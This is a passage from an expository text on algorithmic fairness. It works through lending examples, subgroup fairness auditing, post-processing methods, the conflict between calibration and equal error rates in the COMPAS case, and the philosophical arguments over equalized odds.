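We can add a third group, group 2, to the two groups of 1,000 in the yes/no lending example. It has only 200 applicants, of whom 100 repay and 100 default, and the model predicts badly for them, with an FPR of 20% and a TPR of 30%. Before any adjustment, the model makes 640 errors on the 2,200 applicants, compared with 900 if everyone were rejected.

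As before, each group can reach the points in its own quadrilateral, and the shared point must lie in all of them. Group 2's upper edge runs from (0, 0) to (0.2, 0.3) and then to (1, 1). It is below the other two groups' edges, so group 2 limits the shared TPR at every FPR. At a shared point, the bank makes 900 × (1 − TPR) + 1,300 × FPR errors. The total is lowest at group 2's corner, (0.2, 0.3), with 890 errors. The table compares this with looser requirements. Each entry gives the FPR and then the TPR.

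| Requirement | Group 0 | Group 1 | Group 2 | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40%, 80% | 10%, 40% | 20%, 30% | 640 |
| 10 points of slack for every pair | 20%, 40% | 10%, 40% | 20%, 30% | 740 |
| Groups 0 and 1 equal, 20 points of slack with group 2 | 25%, 50% | 25%, 50% | 20%, 30% | 790 |
| All three equal | 20%, 30% | 20%, 30% | 20%, 30% | 890 |
| Reject everyone | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 900 |

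Under exact equality, group 2's applicants get the same decisions as before, while repayers in the other two groups get 280 fewer loans in total. To reach the shared point, the bank must withdraw half of group 1's approvals at random and approve one in six of the people the model rejected in that group. The bank makes 800 errors on groups 0 and 1 together, as many as if it had rejected all 2,000 people in them. This is levelling down again, but here a group with 9% of the applicants determines the result for the other 91%.

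The result also depends on very little data. If the model had approved 28 of group 2's 100 repayers in the bank's sample instead of 30, every shared point at which the bank still lends would have produced more than 900 errors, so the linear program would have rejected all 2,200 applicants.

### Checking many groups from published totals

An outsider can sometimes check several groups without seeing anyone's outcome. If equalized odds holds, the earlier formula for the approval rate becomes

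approval rate = FPR + base rate × (TPR − FPR),

with the same TPR and FPR for every group. On a chart of approval rate against base rate, all the groups must therefore lie on one straight line. In the example, groups 0 and 2 both have a base rate of 50%, but the model approves 60% of one and 25% of the other, so the two groups cannot have the same error rates. The check has more force with more groups, since any two points with different base rates fit some line. Passing it proves nothing, because different error rates can also produce points on a line.

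Sabato and colleagues go further and use such totals alone to calculate a lower bound on a combination of a model's unfairness and its error. In one of their examples, a health insurer publishes how many people it flags as at risk of diabetes in each American state, and government agencies publish how common diabetes is there. The method suits lending less well, because no agency publishes the share of all applicants in a group who would have repaid.

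### Fair by race and by sex, unfair by both

So far each person has belonged to one group, but an applicant can be a woman, Black and under 30 at once. A bank that tests each attribute separately can miss a large disparity between combinations of attributes. Suppose each cell in this table has 100 repayers and 100 defaulters. Each entry gives the TPR, then the FPR.

| | Women | Men | Both sexes |
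|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 50%, 10% | 90%, 50% | 70%, 30% |
| White applicants | 90%, 50% | 50%, 10% | 70%, 30% |
| Both races | 70%, 30% | 70%, 30% | 70%, 30% |

A lending model can satisfy equalized odds by race and by sex and still give a Black woman who will repay a 50% chance of approval and a white woman who will repay a 90% chance. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) name this problem after the drawing of electoral districts to favour a party. In their extreme example, a classifier approves all Black men and white women and nobody else. They stress that standard training on real data can produce similar patterns without anyone intending it.

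With two yes/no attributes, the bank can treat the four combinations as separate groups, but 18 such attributes would make 2¹⁸ = 262,144 groups. The bank also can't require equal error rates in every possible subgroup, because any imperfect model is unfair to the group of people it misclassifies. Kearns and colleagues therefore choose a structured family of subgroups, such as all combinations of attribute values ("Black and female and under 30"), or all groups defined by a cut-off on a weighted sum of protected attributes.

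They then require, for every subgroup in the family,

(share of all people who are in the subgroup and have outcome 0) × |FPR in the subgroup − overall FPR| ≤ γ,

where γ is a tolerance that the bank chooses. The same definition works for the TPR, with outcome 1 in place of outcome 0, and equalized odds needs both. The weighting by size makes the requirement statistically manageable. The amount of data needed depends on how complex the family of subgroups and the class of models are, and a tiny subgroup that nobody can measure accurately cannot cause a violation.

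It also means small groups get less protection. Here is the TPR version for the three lending groups before any adjustment, when the overall TPR is 61.1%.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayers, as a share of all applicants | 22.7% | 13.6% | 4.5% |
| Distance from the overall TPR | 18.9 points | 21.1 points | 31.1 points |
| Weighted violation | 0.043 | 0.029 | 0.014 |

Group 2 is furthest from the overall rate but has the smallest violation. With γ at 0.02, the bank would have to correct groups 0 and 1 and could leave group 2 alone. With γ at 0.01, a subgroup whose repayers are less than 1% of all applicants passes even if the bank rejects all of those repayers. In slides for a talk, Foulds (2019) objects that the definition "punts on small groups" so that its guarantees carry over to new data. Foulds is right about the effect, but any definition has to deal with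 the lack of data somehow, and changing the formula will not make the error rate for a group of 15 people reliable.

### Why auditing is hard

To audit a model for false positives, Kearns and colleagues look only at people with outcome 0, such as defaulters, and test whether their protected attributes predict which of them the model approved. If the FPR is the same in every subgroup, the attributes don't predict approval. If some rule based on the attributes predicts approval better than guessing, then either the people it picks out or the people it leaves out form a subgroup with an unusual FPR. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding such a rule is equivalent to finding an unfair subgroup when the model approves half of the people with outcome 0.

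Learning theorists call the prediction task weak agnostic learning. They already knew that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient method can succeed on every dataset for combinations of attribute values or for weighted sums with a cut-off. Auditing is equally hard in the worst case. With a handful of attributes this doesn't matter, because the bank can check every cell.

In practice, ordinary machine-learning methods often solve prediction problems that are hard in the worst case, and a bank can use them to audit. If logistic regression or a set of decision trees can predict approvals among defaulters from race, sex and age, the bank has found an unfair subgroup. Failing to find one is weaker evidence that none exists. For example, a plain linear regression on race and sex would miss the pattern in the table above, because neither attribute alone predicts approval.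 Adding a term for the combination of race and sex, or using trees, would reveal it.

### A game between a learner and an auditor

Kearns and colleagues also train models to satisfy their definition. They set up a game between two programs, a Learner that chooses classifiers and an Auditor that chooses subgroups. In the version they used for their experiments, each round has three steps:

1. The Auditor searches for the subgroup with the largest weighted violation, averaged over all the classifiers the Learner has chosen so far. If the violation is above γ, the Auditor puts a penalty on that subgroup.
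2. The penalty changes the cost of errors. If the model approves defaulters in the subgroup too often, approving one of them now costs more, and approving a defaulter outside it costs slightly less.
3. The Learner trains a new classifier that minimises the total cost, using the average of all the penalties so far.

The final model is the whole collection of classifiers, and the bank draws one at random for each decision. Kearns and colleagues prove that if the Learner adds random noise to its costs, the game gets close, in a reasonable number of rounds, to the most accurate model that satisfies the definition. The proof assumes that both programs solve their search problems perfectly, which the hardness result rules out in general. The simpler version above is certain to converge only in the limit.

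Their experiment used data on 1,994 American communities, with 122 features each, to predict whether a community was in the top 30% for violent crime. The protected attributes were 18 features related to race, such as the percentages of different racial groups in the population and in the police force. Both programs used linear regression to search for rules. Most runs had roughly settled after about 8,000 rounds. The resulting models ranged from an error of about 21% with no violation that the Auditor could find to an error of about 12% with a violation of 0.025. Labelling every community low-crime would give an error of 30%.

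With a violation of 0.025, a subgroup containing a quarter of the low-crime communities could have an FPR 14 percentage points from the overall rate. The researchers measured their results on the training data, so the results show that the game can find a compromise, but not how well it would hold for new communities. *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, a follow-up by Kearns, Neel and colleagues, tested the approach more extensively. According to the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), follow-up work from 2019 showed that common remedies, including post-processing, often equalize rates for each attribute separately but leave large gaps for combinations of attributes.

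### Choosing which pairs to compare

Kearns and colleagues compare each subgroup with the whole population. Hossain, Mladenovic and Shah, in *Designing Fairly Fair Classifiers Via Economic Fairness Notions*, let the designer list any pairs of groups, overlapping or not, and compare the two groups in each pair. They borrow their criteria from the economics of dividing resources. Each person has a *utility* between 0 and 1 for each possible decision, which measures how much they value it. A classifier is *group equitable* for a pair of groups if members' average utility from the decisions they receive is the same in both groups, up to a tolerance ε.

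Equalized odds is a special case. Give everyone a utility of 1 for a loan and 0 for a rejection, so that a group's average utility is its approval rate. Then list two pairs:

- young applicants who repay, and experienced applicants who repay;
- young applicants who default, and experienced applicants who default.

Equal utility means equal TPR for the repayers' pair and equal FPR for the defaulters' pair. For 40 cells, the list still has 1,560 entries. The framework also covers cases that equalized odds leaves out, such as when being denied a loan hurts poor people more than rich ones. The utilities can reflect that difference, and the bank then equalizes the average harm instead of the error rate.

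Hossain and colleagues also define *group envy-freeness*, which requires that members of one group do not, on average, prefer the decisions the other group gets. This condition can apply in only one direction. For example, a bank could require that repayers are treated at least as well as defaulters, which equalized odds does not require.

#### How much data the pairs need

A model that treats the listed pairs fairly in the bank's sample may not do so for new applicants. Hossain and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no violation in the sample differs from the true one by more than ε if the sample contains at least

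512 × ln(8|G|/δ) ÷ ε²

pairs of people, where |G| is the number of pairs of groups on the list. For 1,560 entries, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 636,000 pairs of people. A list a thousand times as long needs about 990,000, only 56% more, because the number of entries appears inside a logarithm.

The theorem also requires that the class of models not be too complex relative to the sample. A bank that checks one finished model meets this condition automatically. For a bank that chooses among all linear models with 20 features, the sample size that Hossain and colleagues prove sufficient is about 510 million pairs. The formulas are therefore more useful for showing how the sample size requirement grows than for deciding how many pairs to collect.

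The theorem's measure of a violation also shrinks when the groups are small. It averages over every sampled pair of people, and a pair counts as zero unless one person is in the first listed group and the other is in the second. The violation is therefore the gap between the groups multiplied by the chance that a random pair falls in them. Suppose the 40 cells are equal in size and half the people in each repay. The repayers in one cell are 1/80 of all applicants, so a random pair has a 1/6,400 chance of being a repayer from one given cell followed by a repayer from another. Even if the bank approved every repayer in one cell and none in the other, the violation would be only about 0.00016, far too small to detect with an accuracy of 0.1.

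A bank that wants to protect small cells has to sample from each one. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, about 1,615 repayers and 1,615 defaulters per cell are enough to estimate all 80 rates to within 5 points, and therefore all 1,560 gaps to within 10 points, with 95% confidence. Checking one finished model this way takes about 129,000 people, far fewer than the theorem requires, but a cell with few applicants may not contain 1,615 repayers.

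#### Post-processing without knowing what people want

In yes/no lending, the bank can assume that every applicant wants the loan. But if the bank can reject an applicant, offer a short loan or offer a long one, some applicants may value only the short loan and others only the long one.

Hossain and colleagues prove that post-processing then fails unless the bank knows people's utilities. If two groups have no members in common, a classifier built without that knowledge is guaranteed to be group equitable only if it gives everyone each decision with equal probability, here one in three. If an applicant had a lower chance of a short loan, for example, that loan might be the only thing the applicant wanted. Group envy-freeness is slightly less demanding, but it still requires the bank to treat everyone in the group identically, whatever their applications contain.

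This result concerns equal utility. Post-processing can still achieve the multiclass version of equalized odds that Sabato and colleagues propose, which needs no utilities because it only compares how often each prediction occurs for each true outcome.

### One number per overlapping group

If the groups overlap, a bank that uses a score could set a separate threshold for each combination of groups. Ten overlapping groups, such as women, Black applicants and people under 30, can form up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (Globus-Harris, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) shows that the best rule needs only 10 numbers.

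Take limits on the FPR first. The bank gives each group g a number λ(g), which is positive if the model approves too many of the group's defaulters and negative if it approves too few. For each applicant, it adds up

Λ = sum over all groups of λ(g) × (m(g) − β(g)),

where m(g) is 1 if the applicant is in the group and 0 if not, and β(g) is the share of all defaulters who are in it. The applicant gets a loan if the estimated probability of repaying is above (1 + Λ) ÷ (2 + Λ), provided that 2 + Λ is positive. With no fairness limits, Λ is zero and the threshold is 50%.

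Suppose half of all defaulters are women and half are Black, and the right numbers are 0.4 for women and −0.8 for Black applicants. These two numbers determine four thresholds.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 44% | 29% |
| White applicants | 62% | 55% |

Globus-Harris and colleagues derive a corresponding rule for the false negative rate. Equalized odds constrains both the false positive and false negative rates, so the same reasoning gives two numbers per group, one for each rate. The threshold becomes (1 + Λ₁) ÷ (2 + Λ₁ + Λ₂), where Λ₁ is the sum of the false positive numbers and Λ₂ is the sum of the false negative numbers.

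The saving comes from enforcing fewer limits. Equalizing rates for women and for Black applicants can still leave a gap for Black women, as in the earlier table. If the bank also wants to protect the four combinations of sex and race, it has to add them to the list as separate groups.

A program finds the λ values through a game like the one between the Learner and the Auditor, but it never retrains a model. It starts with every λ at zero, applies the resulting thresholds, adjusts the λ values for groups outside the tolerance, and repeats. The final rule uses the thresholds from a randomly chosen round for each decision. This step needs no outcome data, because the program uses the score to estimate how many people in each group will default. But if the score overstates repayment in a small group, the program will miscalculate that group's error rates, and the bank will not notice without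 checking real outcomes.

The accuracy guarantee requires a *multicalibrated* score. Calibration by group covers a few groups, while multicalibration covers a large collection of overlapping sets, which here includes each protected group and the people each rival model would approve. With such a score, the post-processed classifier is nearly as accurate as the best fair model in the class of rivals. Multicalibration is a much weaker requirement than the perfect score that Hardt and colleagues' theorem assumes, and a bank can achieve it with a realistic amount of data.

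Globus-Harris and colleagues tested the method on Pennsylvania census data, with sex and detailed race codes as overlapping groups. They used an ordinary gradient boosting score that had not been multicalibrated. With a tolerance of 0.01 and 2,000 rounds, the error was 19.9% and the largest violation was 0.0098. Like Kearns and colleagues, they weight violations by group size, so a group whose members with outcome 0 make up 10% of the population could still have an FPR almost 10 points from the overall rate, and the limit has no effect for Pennsylvania's smallest racial groups.

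### Training against the worst group

Another way to avoid thousands of constraints is to correct only the group currently doing worst. Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues (2026), in *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification*, do this while training models to diagnose disease from images. Here outcome 1 means the patient has the disease, so a low TPR means missed diagnoses and a high FPR means false alarms.

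In each training batch of 64 images, the program computes the average predicted probability for every age band, race and sex. Among patients who have the disease, it finds the group with the lowest average, which is at most risk of missed diagnoses. Among patients who don't, it finds the group with the highest average, which is at most risk of false alarms. It then adds a penalty if the lowest-scoring sick patients in the first group rank below the highest-scoring healthy patients in the batch, and a matching penalty for the healthy patients in the second group. These groups can change from batch to batch.

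They tested this on 3,300 eye scans for glaucoma and on 82,282 chest X-rays for three conditions, repeating each experiment with six random seeds. To measure disparity, they divide the lowest group TPR by the highest, do the same for the FPR, and subtract the average of the two ratios from 1, so 0 is best. They then average the results over age, race and sex. AUC is the area under the ROC curve.

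| | Eye scans | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Disparity, ordinary training | 0.354 | 0.254 |
| Disparity, worst-group penalty | 0.226 | 0.127 |
| AUC, ordinary training | 0.845 | 0.749 |
| Loss of AUC from the penalty | 0.006 | 0.007 |

None of the five other fairness methods tested had a lower disparity than the penalty on either dataset. The closest on eye scans reached a disparity of 0.252 and lost 0.061 of AUC, ten times as much as the penalty did. Both halves of the penalty matter, since using either one alone on the eye scans left the disparity at about 0.25.

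Because the measure uses ratios, TPRs of 76% and 80% with FPRs of 5% and 10% give a disparity of 0.275, although neither gap exceeds 5 points. A batch of 64 chest X-rays also contains only about 13 patients with a given condition, spread across several racial groups, so chance partly determines which group looks worst. Kurian and colleagues expect the method to help with combinations of attributes too, but they report results only for age, race and sex one at a time, so it could leave a pattern like the one in the race and sex table in place.

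The method does have an advantage for a lender that is not allowed to use group data in individual decisions. The program requires group data only during training, and the finished model applies one threshold to everyone.

### Why the largest gap is too large

All these methods depend on finding the group that is furthest from the others, and with many small groups, chance alone will make some group look bad. Suppose a bank measures TPR on 5,000 repayers, divided evenly into groups, and the true TPR is 80% in every group. The highest and lowest measured rates will differ on average by about 3 points with 5 groups, 15 points with 40 groups, and 28 points with 100 groups.

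*De-biasing "bias" measurement* confirms in simulations that splitting 5,000 people into more and smaller groups, from 5 up to 150, makes all six summary measures it tests overstate disparities more. Comparisons between attributes are therefore misleading too. If a bank splits the same applicants into 15 age bands and into 40 languages, its model will tend to look less fair by language than by age, even when the true differences are the same size.

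The paper proposes measuring the variance of the rates across groups and subtracting the part that sampling error would produce anyway:

corrected variance = variance of the measured rates − average squared standard error,

with negative results counted as zero. In the example with 100 groups of 50, both terms are about 0.0032 on average, so the corrected figure is close to zero, as it should be. For bootstrap intervals, the amount to subtract roughly doubles, because of the noise that resampling adds. In four simulated scenarios, 95% bootstrap intervals with the larger correction contained the true value 93% to nearly 100% of the time. When all the groups really were equal, intervals without it never did.

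The correction can change an audit's conclusion. On census income data, with 40 groups formed from five races and eight age bands, the uncorrected intervals for the variance in TPR across groups showed a clear disparity, but the corrected intervals included zero. That doesn't prove the model treated the groups equally, because the smallest age band had about 15 people in the test data, too few to detect any but a very large gap. The variance also doesn't identify which group is worse off, so an auditor still needs the table of rates and their intervals.

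The same noise affects enforcement. Post-processing treats each cell's measured rates as exact, so with 40 cells, a small cell with an unlucky sample is likely to set the ceiling. The bank then makes decisions worse for everyone else to match an error rate that may be due to chance. It can reduce this risk by merging the smallest cells or by setting the slack for each pair in proportion to the standard error of its gap, but both methods give people in the smallest cells less protection.

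## Equal error rates against calibrated scores

A bank with two large groups and plenty of data avoids the noise problem, but more data cannot remove the conflict between equal error rates and calibrated scores. As in the mortgage example, equal error rates make an approval mean different things in groups with different base rates. This conflict explains how ProPublica and the company behind COMPAS could both cite correct figures and still disagree.

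### The developer's reply

ProPublica compared how often COMPAS mislabelled Black and white defendants, separately for those who went on to reoffend and those who did not. Northpointe objected in its 2016 *Response to ProPublica* that these error rates ignored the different rates at which Black and white defendants reoffended. It instead compared how often defendants whom COMPAS rated higher risk reoffended. By ProPublica's counts, the two races were only 4 points apart on this measure, or about 6 points after Barenstein's correction. Northpointe concluded that the scales were equally accurate for both races.

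Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that both claims held in ProPublica's data. At each score from 1 to 10, roughly the same share of Black and white defendants reoffended. Precision was also roughly equal when the cut-off for high risk was a score of 5 or higher. But error rates differed between the groups at every cut-off, including the stricter ones that ProPublica's critics preferred.

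The two sides were answering different questions. A judge who sees a high rating wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend, while a defendant who will not reoffend wants to know how likely they are to get a high rating anyway.

### Why a yes/no rule cannot satisfy both

Suppose a share p of a group will repay. Out of every 100 applicants, the bank approves 100 × p × TPR repayers and 100 × (1 − p) × FPR defaulters. Dividing one by the other gives the odds that an approved applicant repays:

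precision ÷ (1 − precision) = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [TPR ÷ FPR]

Chouldechova states the same identity with the FPR on the left. If two groups have the same TPR and FPR, the last bracket is the same for both, so they can have equal precision only if they have equal base rates.

In the yes/no lending example, post-processing gave both groups a TPR of 50% and an FPR of 25%, so the last bracket is 2. Half of group 0 repays, so the odds of repayment among its approved applicants are 1 × 2, or 2 to 1, and the precision is 66.7%. In group 1 only 30% repay, so the odds are 0.43 × 2, or 0.86 to 1, and the precision is 46.2%, which means more than half of group 1's loans now end in default.

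Before the adjustment, the groups' precision was only 3.5 points apart. The model's TPR was four times its FPR in group 1 and twice its FPR in group 0, which largely offset group 1's lower base rate. Equalized odds removed this offset by making the ratio the same in both groups. At a TPR of 50%, the bank would need an FPR of 10.7% in group 1 to match group 0's precision of 66.7%, and no rule derived from this model can achieve that.

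The identity still allows equal error rates and equal precision if the bank never approves a defaulter. Precision is then 100% in every group, whatever the base rates, even if the bank turns away half the repayers. This exception disappears if rejected applicants in both groups must also be equally likely to be repayers. The same algebra then requires a TPR of 100% as well as an FPR of zero, which only a perfect predictor achieves.

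### The theorem for scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They consider three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within each group.
- People with outcome 1 have the same average score in both groups.
- People with outcome 0 have the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the base rates are equal. Equalized odds for a score is stricter than the last two conditions because it requires the whole distribution of scores to match. So, except in those two cases, the theorem also rules out meeting the first condition and equalized odds together.

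The proof needs only one fact about calibrated scores, which is that a group's average score equals its base rate. Call the average score x among defaulters and y among repayers. Then p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, which rearranges to

1 − y = x × (1 − p) ÷ p.

The left side is how far repayers' average score falls short of 100%. In group 0, where p is 50%, it equals x. In group 1, where p is 30%, it is 2.33 times x. If defaulters average 18% in both groups, repayers must average 82% in group 0 and 58% in group 1. Both averages can match across the groups only when x is zero and y is 100%.

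Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. Their proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies equally to a loan officer's hunches. They don't recommend which condition to drop.

*The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2018) shows that low prediction error often implies calibration, without extra computation. A bank that trains only for accuracy will therefore usually end up with a nearly calibrated score and unequal error rates.

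### Keeping calibration and one error condition

*On Fairness and Calibration*, by Pleiss and four colleagues, shows that a bank can combine calibration with a relaxed form of equalized odds that equalizes one quantity across groups, such as the average score of repayers or a weighted sum of the two kinds of error. Equalizing two different quantities of this type again requires a perfect predictor.

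The method works by discarding information about the better-predicted group. Suppose the bank has calibrated scores for both groups and wants repayers in both to have the same average score.

| Average score | Group 0, before | Group 0, after | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayers | 70% | 58% | 58% |
| Defaulters | 30% | 42% | 18% |

The bank picks 60% of group 0 at random and replaces their scores with the group's base rate, 50%. The score remains calibrated, because half of the randomly chosen people do repay. But the gap between the groups' defaulters has grown from 12 points to 24, and most of group 0 now have scores that don't depend on their applications.

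This works only if the worse-predicted group's score is good enough. Replacing every score in group 0 with the base rate would bring its repayers' average down to 50%. If group 1's repayers averaged only 45%, no calibrated score for group 0 could match them. The paper found such a case in COMPAS, where equalizing the average scores of people who did not reoffend would have required a score for white defendants worse than giving them all the base rate. On income data, it was possible to equalize one kind of error between women and men, but doing so widened the gap in the other. The change did little harm only on a heart-disease dataset, where the groups' combined error rates were already similar.

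The method assumes that the bank cannot improve its predictions for the worse-off group. Under that assumption, no other calibrated method could do better, so the objection to random withholding is an objection to combining equal error rates with calibration. If the bank can improve its predictions, doing so is the better remedy, as the paper concludes about COMPAS.

### Newer results and what they assume

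Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, replace the all-or-nothing theorem with a sum. They take the gap between the groups' average scores among repayers, the gap among defaulters, and the miscalibration between groups, and weight each by how many people it affects and how evenly the two groups are mixed there. The weighted total always equals

mean squared error × (group 1's share of all repayers − group 1's share of all defaulters).

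In the table above, group 1 makes up 37.5% of repayers and 58.3% of defaulters. The mean squared error starts at 0.138, so the weighted total is −0.029, where the minus sign means lower scores for group 1. When the bank withholds information, it closes one gap, but the error rises to 0.168 and the total moves to −0.035, about a fifth larger in magnitude. While the groups' shares stay fixed, only a more accurate score can shrink the total.

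The identity assumes that the score is calibrated for the population as a whole. It also adds signed gaps, so a gap against one group can cancel a gap against the other. The total can therefore be small even when the individual gaps are large.

Calibration does not guarantee equal precision once the bank turns scores into decisions. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, applied the most accurate threshold to calibrated American credit scores. Precision was 91% for white people and 79% for Black people, and the share of rejected people who would have repaid was 20% and 13% respectively. Their algorithm finds the most accurate rule that equalizes both figures across the groups, at 91% and 23%. Accuracy falls from 88.2% to 86.8%, and the rule must decide some white applicants' cases by lottery. Among the rules that equalize both figures, the algorithm can also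 find the one closest to equalized odds. It assumes that the score has a finite number of values and is calibrated in every group, and that the bank may use group membership. With many groups, a rule that equalizes both figures may not exist.

Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, show that a calibrated score can also lead a rational decision-maker to decisions with equal error rates. In the post-processed lending example, 66.7% of approved applicants and 40% of rejected applicants in group 0 would repay, compared with 46.2% and 22.2% in group 1. Suppose a vendor gives each applicant a score equal to the repayment rate for their group and decision. The score is calibrated in both groups, and a lender that approves everyone above 45% reproduces the equalized odds decisions without using anyone's group. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since average scores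 still differ between the groups. The result depends on the lender's break-even point. A lender that weighs both errors equally would approve only people above 50%, and so would reject all of group 1.

All these results treat base rates as fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* drops that assumption. In its model, people decide whether to behave well, for instance by complying with a tax rule, after comparing the cost to them with the expected reward. A person complies if

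stakes × (TPR − FPR) ≥ personal cost,

where the stakes are what a favourable decision is worth. The institution first equalizes error rates by post-processing, then changes the stakes for each group until both comply at the same rate. With equal base rates, error rates and precision can both be equal.

In one of the paper's examples, 50% of one group and 16% of the other would comply with no incentive. Rewarding only the second group brings both to 50%. The statistics are then equal because people in different groups get different rewards for the same decision. If compliance costs one group more across the board, equalizing the groups requires unequal stakes. If the cost distributions cross, equal stakes can work, but sometimes only by penalizing good behaviour, which in another example lowers compliance to 16% in both groups.

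The model assumes that people know the rule in advance, can still change their behaviour and want the favourable decision. These assumptions may hold for paying bills on time, but they don't hold for a past criminal record or a medical condition. For a bank, different stakes would mean something like cheaper loans for one group, which raises the same legal problems as group thresholds.

Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that no finite checklist of criteria can certify fairness. If two groups' data differ at all, and a model passes every test on the list, there is another test that it fails. Their tests compare averages between groups, including averages of features such as the length of a credit history. The theorem is therefore worrying only if every difference between groups counts as unfair, and many people would reject that premise.

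### One threshold and two risk distributions

Error rates can differ between groups even when a lender has an accurate score and applies one rule to everyone. Suppose the score is each applicant's true chance of repaying, the lender approves anyone above 50%, and each age group has 1,000 applicants.

| | Experienced | Young |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 80% | 600 people | 200 people |
| Score of 60% | 200 people | 200 people |
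| Score of 20% | 200 people | 600 people |
| Base rate | 64% | 40% |
| TPR | 94% | 70% |
| FPR | 56% | 20% |
| Precision | 75% | 70% |

Applicants with the same score get the same decision regardless of age. The TPR and FPR still differ between age groups because each rate is an average over everyone on one side of the threshold, and the groups have different numbers of people far from it. Economists and statisticians call this *infra-marginality*. Decisions about people close to the threshold show whether a lender holds the groups to the same standard, but the TPR and FPR also count people far from it.

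The table shows that precision has the same defect. Infra-marginality is therefore a reason to check calibration at each score and then check that the threshold is the same for everyone, but not a reason to prefer Northpointe's measure at a given cut-off to ProPublica's.

Enforcing equality here would hold the two groups to different standards. To raise young repayers' TPR to 94% without changing decisions for the experienced group, the bank would have to approve about four in five of the young applicants with only a 20% chance of repaying, while still rejecting experienced applicants with the same chance.

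The argument depends on how good the score is. Of the 600 young applicants at 20%, 120 will repay, and the bank cannot tell which ones. If nobody could know, the single threshold looks fair. If the bank never collected the data that would identify them, those 120 people bear the burden of its ignorance, which Hardt and colleagues wanted to shift to the lender. The table is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to tell them apart.

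### The philosophical dispute

Some philosophers conclude from examples like this that equal error rates are not part of fairness. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, examines eleven statistical criteria and argues that none of them, except perhaps calibration within groups, is necessary for a fair prediction. He describes a plainly fair algorithm that makes the best possible predictions, then shows that it violates the other criteria even when the groups have equal base rates.

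People in two rooms each have a coin whose probability of heads is known. The algorithm uses that probability as the score and predicts heads if it is above 50%. Each room has 20 people. In room A, 12 coins have a 75% chance of heads and 8 have a 12.5% chance. In room B, 10 coins have a 60% chance and 10 have a 40% chance. The expected number of heads is 10 in each room, but the expected false positive rate is 30% in room A and 40% in room B, and the expected false negative rate is 10% in room A and 40% in room B. The algorithm uses all the available information and ignores which room a person is in, so it is hard to see whom it treats unfairly.

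Hedden concedes that unequal error rates may be some evidence of unfairness, and he is writing mainly about predictions, which a lender could still use unfairly. Calibration is also a weak requirement. A bank that gives every young applicant the young group's average repayment rate has a perfectly calibrated score, but if that rate is below its threshold, it will reject every young person who would have repaid, and the group's error rates would show this.

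In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarises a different reply, which she wrote with three colleagues. A coin's bias is a property of that coin, whereas a lender estimates an applicant's chance of repaying from the records of similar people. They argue that group criteria may matter for predictions like the lender's even if they don't matter for coins. A defender of Hedden can answer that this difference is a reason to get better evidence about individuals but doesn't explain why error rates must be equal.

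Robert Long (2021), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, argues more narrowly that equality of false positive rates is morally irrelevant. A group's rate depends on who else is in the group and is not a risk each member faces. In the lending table, 30% of young repayers are rejected, but those with scores of 60% or 80% are never rejected and those with scores of 20% always are. Long prefers calibration, which lets a lender treat people alike when the evidence about them is alike. The best reply is that reliable young people may end up with worse evidence than equally reliable older people, and a method that starts from the evidence cannot correct for that.

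Deborah Hellman, a legal scholar, defends a role for error rates in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). She argues that fairness mainly concerns what a lender does to people, while precision bears on what it should believe about them. The balance between false positives and false negatives is more relevant to fairness because it reflects how the lender trades one harm against the other. A lender that errs towards caution with one group and generosity with another may be giving their interests unequal weight.

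Infra-marginality is the main difficulty for this argument. In the lending table, the ratio of FPR to FNR is about 9 to 1 for experienced applicants and 2 to 3 for young ones, even though the bank weighs the two errors identically in both groups. This example shows why Hellman treats an unequal ratio only as a sign of possible unfairness, not as proof. An auditor who finds one should compare the groups' thresholds.

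Grant (2023), in *Equalized Odds Is a Requirement of Algorithmic Fairness*, makes the strongest claim for the criterion, but only after changing it. His version requires that equally *qualified* people have the same chance of a favourable decision, whatever their group. When the qualification is a disposition, such as being a reliable borrower, it depends on the person's real chance of repaying at the time of the decision. If a bank requires a 50% chance of repayment, an applicant with a 60% chance is qualified even if they later default.

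This version answers the coin case. Everyone with a 60% coin really is likely to get heads, and the algorithm classifies all of them correctly, so both rooms have error rates of zero. The error rates in the lending table are also zero if the scores are the applicants' real chances. The remaining unfairness is the kind Grant wants to capture, where the evidence misrepresents some people. He argues that social marginalization tends to produce evidence that people lack a qualification they have. COMPAS, for instance, uses risk factors that in effect measure a person's economic opportunities, which can make low-risk people from poor backgrounds look dangerous.

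Nobody can observe a person's real chance of repaying. A bank has only scores and recorded outcomes, so it can only run the ordinary test, which again has the problem of infra-marginality. Grant accepts that we cannot perfectly tell whether this kind of fairness has been achieved, and that his version normally conflicts with calibration when base rates differ. For example, if race carries information about risk that the rest of the file does not, a calibrated score has to use race, which he regards as racial profiling.

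Hedden, Long and Grant disagree about whether a lender that makes the best use of its evidence has done all that fairness requires. If it has, a gap in error rates is at most a reason to check the score and the threshold. If fairness also depends on how well the evidence reflects each person, the lender owes something to the 120 young repayers it cannot identify, and requiring equal error rates is one rough way to make it meet that obligation. Grant's paper leaves open why fairness should require this.

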